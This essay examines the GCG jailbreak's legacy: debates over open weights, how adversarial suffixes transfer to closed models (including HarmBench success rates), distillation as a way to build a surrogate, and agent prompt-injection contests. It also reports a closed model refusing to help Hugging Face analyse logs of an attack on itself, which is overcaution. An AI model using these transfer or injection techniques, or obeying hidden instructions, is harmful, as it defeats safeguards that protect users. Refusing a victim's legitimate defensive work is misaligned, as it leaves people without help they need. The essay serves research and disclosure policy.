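Kolter and Fredrikson defended open models in Fortune, but there is no good reason to attribute that defense to Zou, who said little in public about open weights in 2023. He and Kolter appeared that September on an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman*, but none of the episode's roughly 30 listed chapters is about whether companies should release weights.

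Zou's clearest statement on open models came in April 2025, when he and Hausenloy wrote in *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* that open-source AI poses "the most serious challenge to model robustness" (Zou and Hausenloy, 2025). Someone who has the weights can test attacks without being noticed or banned, remove the safety measures and train the model to be more dangerous. They cited researchers who spent $200 to strip the safeguards from Llama 2 while preserving its general abilities.

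They also make the transfer argument, though without mentioning GCG. They write that open models are "perfect testing grounds" for attacks that might work on other systems, and that open models make available dangerous abilities that companies block in closed ones. They add that because a single unsafe open model could be enough to cause widespread harm, developers have less incentive to make their own open models safe.

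Zou and Hausenloy conclude that careful engineering and monitoring can make closed models "meaningfully secure", but that open models may make this security pointless. The transfer of attacks from open to closed models can't support that conclusion alone, because closed models wouldn't be meaningfully secure if suffixes built on open models reliably defeated them. The argument works better if it is about substitution, where a criminal whom Claude turns away uses an open model instead, but this requires an open model good enough for the task.

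In the essay, Zou and Hausenloy ask policymakers, companies and researchers to weigh open access against safety, and to apply safeguards consistently to important closed systems. They don't call for a ban, and they don't discuss the benefit that Kolter and Fredrikson had stressed, that researchers need open models to find flaws. Because Zou and Hausenloy wrote the essay together, readers can't tell which of them contributed a given argument, or whether Zou had changed his mind since 2023.

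Zou also has a business interest in the subject. His author page at AI Frontiers, the magazine that published the essay, lists him as a cofounder and the chief technology officer of Gray Swan. The essay discloses that one of its authors cofounded the company, and it presents two of Gray Swan's defended models as the most resilient of 25 in a contest the company ran. The Center for AI Safety funds the magazine.

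Carlini, who joined the paper for its December 2023 revision, leaned the other way in *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview recorded around February 2025. He said that open source had so far "only been good for computer security and safety in general". He disliked relying on closed access for protection because he wanted models to be safe in themselves and "not just safe because someone has locked them down". GCG illustrates his concern, since ChatGPT was vulnerable to it even though its weights were hidden.

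He expected that nobody would be able to secure open models against misuse in the near future. He had worked with students who broke several defenses meant to stop people from retraining an open model for harmful purposes. He compared a language model to a hammer, which nobody can design to be useful for building things but useless for dangerous purposes.

Carlini favored openness mainly because he feared concentration of power. He would worry about a few companies having sole control of AI even if models never became superhuman. He drew a parallel with the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Releasing it helped terrorists communicate in secret, but it also gave everyone online banking and protected dissidents, and Carlini thought these benefits clearly outweighed the harm.

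He also said the parallel with encryption might fail, because encryption could not become more dangerous than perfect encryption, whereas nobody knew how capable AI models would become. If someone built a "magic box" that could break into any government system, he would probably oppose giving it to everyone. Even then he hesitated, because defenders could use it to find and fix their own flaws. He called anyone completely certain of either answer "way overconfident" and said he might change his own mind within a few years.

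### Open models as a tool for defenders in 2026

Carlini's question about hacking had become much less hypothetical by 2026. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) described how OpenAI researchers testing a system accidentally let an autonomous agent attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions and gained access to some datasets and credentials.

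Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent advocate of open models, focused mainly on how Hugging Face investigated the attack. The company first tried to analyze the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. It then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so it didn't have to send sensitive logs and stolen credentials to another company. Ng concluded that open models make cyber defense easier and that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

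The incident supports part of this. Safeguards that can't tell an attacker from a victim can hurt the victim, and a model that runs locally has an advantage when the data are sensitive. But it is a single case, and Ng overstates it when he writes that "other closed models" failed to help, since his account describes only one refusal. A closed-model company could also relax its safeguards for defenders whose identity it had checked, although they would still have to send the company their data.

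Ng's case for openness also differs from the one Kolter and Fredrikson made in 2023. They valued open models because researchers could study them to find flaws that closed models shared, while Ng values them because defenders can use them without asking permission. He doesn't mention GCG or transfer, and the Hugging Face incident isn't evidence about whether open weights help people break closed models.

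Ng also says that open models have "almost caught up" with the best closed ones. If so, attackers have less reason to transfer attacks from open models to closed ones. Breaking into a closed model is worthwhile mainly when it can do something that an open model can't, and an attacker who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards directly. As the gap narrows, the case against open weights depends less on the argument from GCG and more on what the open models themselves can do.

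## Later tests of transfer and later releases by the authors, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, two groups repeated parts of the 2023 experiments to test how well GCG suffixes transferred to other models. Both found that the suffixes did transfer, but less consistently than the original results suggested.

### The 2024 tests

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) built new suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, as Zou and colleagues had, and tested them on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each of three combinations of surrogate models, so that the result would not depend on a single suffix, and measured how much each one raised the share of harmful replies.

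The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, and failed on others, with an average gain of zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Meade and colleagues linked this to how developers had taught the models to refuse. The resistant models had gone through preference optimization, which trains a model toward the replies that people or another model prefer. Models that had only learned to copy example replies often refused plain requests just as well, but suffixes broke them far more easily. When Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model on the replies of the robust Llama 2 chat model, the base model learned to refuse but not to resist GCG.

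Meade and colleagues found that suffixes built on the smaller Llama 2 chat model failed on the next size up, and vice versa, although both belong to the same family. This counts against the idea that suffixes transfer because models learn from much the same text. The evidence is limited, though, because GCG often failed to break these models in the 24 hours allowed. Suffixes built directly on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points, so they had little effect to transfer.

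Among closed models, Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew no firm conclusion because OpenAI could have patched either model or put filters around it.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack on more closed models. Zou and Wang were among its authors, so this was partly a retest by the attack's creators. The team built suffixes using two Vicuna and two Llama 2 models, then tried them on eight closed models. The table shows the success rate in percent on 200 standard harmful requests and includes, for comparison, TAP, an attack that needs only the target's replies.

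| Closed model | Request alone | Suffix built on open models | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 16.5 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | 35.0 | 55.8 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 10.0 | 14.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 7.0 | 21.0 | 41.7 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
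| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | 39.0 |

The suffixes still clearly worked on GPT-3.5, but they added only four points on the June version of GPT-4. In the 2023 paper, a single suffix had worked on about a third of requests to GPT-4. The June version predates the paper, so unless OpenAI changed it later, the company's response to the paper can't explain the drop. The suffixes did better on the November version than on the June one, so there is no sign that OpenAI had trained the November version to resist them. The Claude and Gemini figures are harder to interpret because both services had filters that the researchers could not turn off.

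Some of the drop probably comes from the test requests, because AdvBench, the 2023 test set, was repetitive. Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviors in it, and Meade and colleagues found 25 requests containing the word "bomb". A suffix that works on one request about bombs will probably work on another, so the 388 requests in the 2023 test amounted to far fewer independent trials.

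HarmBench also complicates Meade and colleagues' account of which models resist. Baichuan 2 7B, an open model, was trained with reinforcement learning for harmlessness, yet the transferred suffixes raised its compliance rate from 14% to 64%. Preference training may help, but it isn't enough by itself.

Neither study establishes why suffixes transfer. The distillation explanation fits GPT-3.5's vulnerability but doesn't predict such a large gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and neither group tested it by varying the training of its surrogate models.

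### What makes a jailbreak transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran such a test in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, though only on open models. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to each of 313 harmful requests and sent every resulting prompt ten times to each of 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A separate model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A jailbreak's strength on one model was its average score over the ten replies. It counted as succeeding on another model if at least one of its ten replies there scored 0.5 or more.

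They also measured how alike two models were, using 10,000 harmless prompts. Inside a model, each prompt becomes a long list of numbers, and prompts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. For each prompt, Angell and colleagues found its 100 nearest neighbors in each model, then calculated

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{|N_A\cap N_B|}{|N_A\cup N_B|}$$

where *N<sub>A</sub>* is the set of all pairs of a prompt and one of its neighbors in model *A*. The result is 1 if the two models agree on every neighbor and 0 if they agree on none.

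A jailbreak's strength on one model helped predict whether it would succeed on another, and was generally a better predictor when the models were similar. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, though jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models.

Angell and colleagues then made models more alike through distillation. They trained three models to imitate how a model from another family replied to 52,000 harmless requests. In the pair that changed most, a Qwen model imitating a larger Gemma model, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied. The team also ran GCG on each imitator before and after training, and the suffixes found after training always transferred better.

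This is the best evidence so far for the distillation explanation, and for Kolter's suggestion in December 2023 that an attacker could distill a hardened model into a new surrogate. The attacker wouldn't have to ask the target anything suspicious, since harmless replies were enough in the study. The finding is also compatible with the explanation Kolter preferred, because training on the same text could make models alike too. The study can't show which mattered more for ChatGPT in 2023, and it doesn't give a success rate against closed models, which often have filters that open models lack.

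### Breaking closed models without open weights

Later researchers broke closed models without using a surrogate model, so open weights are not necessary for such attacks. In HarmBench, one of these attacks, TAP, succeeded more often than the transferred suffixes on six of the eight closed models, and three times as often on the June version of GPT-4. Open weights may still make an attack cheaper or harder to detect.

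This supports part of the authors' 2023 defense of open models, Kolter's view that closing every model would not keep attackers out. It also weakens that defense, because outside researchers can find some weaknesses in closed models without having open ones to study.

A public contest in spring 2025 showed that transfer doesn't have to start from an open model either. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which Zou wrote with colleagues at his company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes the results. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models without knowing which one they were facing. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools, in this case simulated ones such as a customer database or an online shop. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 of which got an agent to break its rules.

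The researchers then tried the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models, such as the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the most likely to work elsewhere. The open model Llama 3.3 70B was among the most vulnerable to transferred attacks. Models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses, much as Angell and colleagues' results would predict. But people wrote these attacks, often as fake system instructions or reasoning, so they may transfer for different reasons than GCG's strings of gibberish.

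According to the written summary of his talk, Davies found that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise. This figure concerns attacks on the open models themselves. Stripping the safeguards out of an open model doesn't give anyone a prompt that works on Claude or ChatGPT, so the figure is not evidence that open models help people break closed ones.

Other numbers in Davies's talk suggest that open models may be getting less useful for rehearsing attacks. His team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and over seven hours for another released six months later. He attributed such gains to deliberate investment by companies, for instance in separate classifiers that watch for harmful conversations, and not to smarter models. An attacker can't use an open model to rehearse against a company's private classifier if the open model lacks that classifier. Protection also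 varies by type of request. On a single model, the team took about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests.

The latest direct measurements of transfer in these studies are from 2024, on models that companies have long since replaced. None of the studies measured how often a GCG suffix built on a current open model works on the closed models of 2026.

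### What the authors released after 2023

Zou, Wang and their co-authors again published their code with HarmBench. They said they had trimmed the test requests to leave out details that could help someone do harm, and they released copyrighted passages only as hashes, which can't be turned back into text.

HarmBench also gave some support to Fredrikson's argument that defenders need working attacks. Mazeika and colleagues used the GCG code to adversarially train a version of Mistral 7B. GCG then succeeded on none of the 200 standard requests, compared with 90.5% for Zephyr, a similar model without this training. The new model scored 6.0 on a test of conversational ability, slightly below the 6.5 scored by Mistral's own chat version. But TAP still broke it on 76.5% of requests, so the training was far from a general defense against jailbreaks.

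In 2023, the authors found the attack on their own and told the companies a few days before publishing. The companies were more involved in the 2025 contest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor it, along with the UK AI Security Institute, so they knew in advance that people would be attacking their models. Some of the models in the contest were unreleased. British and American government institutes coordinated the judging. The contest also included models from Amazon, xAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. The main text of the paper doesn't specify when or how each developer received the successful attacks.

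The team published success rates, descriptions of common tactics and some shortened examples. It also selected 4,700 successful attacks for a benchmark called ART. Within 10 to 100 tries per task, these attacks got most of the 19 models tested, including two that had not been in the contest, to break nearly every rule. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* is unclear about how much of this would be public. The team promises in the abstract to release the benchmark, but in the introduction it promises public "test cases" and a private leaderboard, partly to prevent misuse. If the attacks stayed private, the authors were much more cautious than in 2023, when they posted code that could produce new attacks.

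*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Zou, Fredrikson and Kolter, reports on a contest in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a document. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

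Dziemian and colleagues released the contest software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. The attacks published in 2023 had drawn attention because they did work on closed models. The new selection gives other researchers real examples to study without giving anyone a working attack on ChatGPT or Claude, but it does less to protect people who run Qwen. Because the team chose attacks that had failed to transfer, the set can't show how often attacks on open models transfer in general.

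### Gray Swan's interest and the authors' current views

Gray Swan, which Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson founded, runs these contests and makes money from AI security. It sells Shade, an automated attacker for testing models, and Cygnal, a filter that checks what goes into and out of an agent. Kolter and Fredrikson were interviewed on the Latent Space podcast in June 2026 (*Red-Teaming after Mythos*), and Fredrikson said that many contests come from the needs of the AI companies that sponsor them.

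Gray Swan benefits commercially when its research finds that every model is vulnerable. It also benefits from keeping good attacks private, since Kolter said that it uses its attack capabilities to train Cygnal. This gives the authors a reason besides safety to release less than they did as academics in 2023. The company's commercial interest doesn't make the findings wrong, and Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute has also broken every model it tested. Kolter also has a tie to OpenAI, where he sits on the board and its safety and security committee.

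In the interview, Kolter said that models were getting better at resisting attacks, but only because companies trained them to, since making a model bigger does not make it more robust. He also said that Shade was now better than people at breaking models. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that Shade found more flaws in a fixed time but was not yet "superhuman".

Fredrikson returned to Kolter's 2023 comparison with a buffer overflow and said AI still had no equally clear remedy. Kolter thought complete protection was unlikely soon, just as nobody expects bug-free software, but that people could still use AI productively. He was more hopeful about the long run because he expected AI agents to speed up research into how models work internally.

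Kolter worried about attacks that affect many users at once. In 2023, the concern was that one string might work on several companies' chatbots. He later pointed out that "everyone is using a few models", so a flaw in one popular coding agent could affect many businesses even if the attack didn't transfer to other systems.

He also called himself "a huge fan" of open-source models, but he was talking about open filter models that compete with Cygnal. We can't infer from this whether he would still defend the open release of any model, however capable. Latent Space did not ask him or Fredrikson about that or about the decision to publish GCG.

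### Disclosure when several companies share a flaw

Gray Swan's contests reach several developers at once, but an independent researcher who finds a transferable jailbreak still has to contact each one. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini co-authored, proposes that researchers use a standard form to report flaws, and that companies accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. It also calls for shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone a flaw might affect, and cites jailbreaks that transfer between providers as a reason for urgency. With such a system, Zou and his co-authors could have filed one report in July 2023, and there would be a record of who received it and when. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that many developers still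 had no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, which suggests that the industry had made little progress on these proposals.

By 2026, a reported jailbreak could have much larger consequences than in 2023. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Cody (2026) reports in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

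The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its understanding was that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, likewise wrote that officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

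If Anthropic was right about the reason, every customer lost access to two leading models for weeks because of one jailbreak of disputed importance. When Zou and his co-authors published GCG, OpenAI thanked them and ChatGPT stayed online. A researcher who finds a similar jailbreak now has to consider how governments will react as well as whether the company can fix it. Companies also have a stronger reason to want jailbreak reports kept private.
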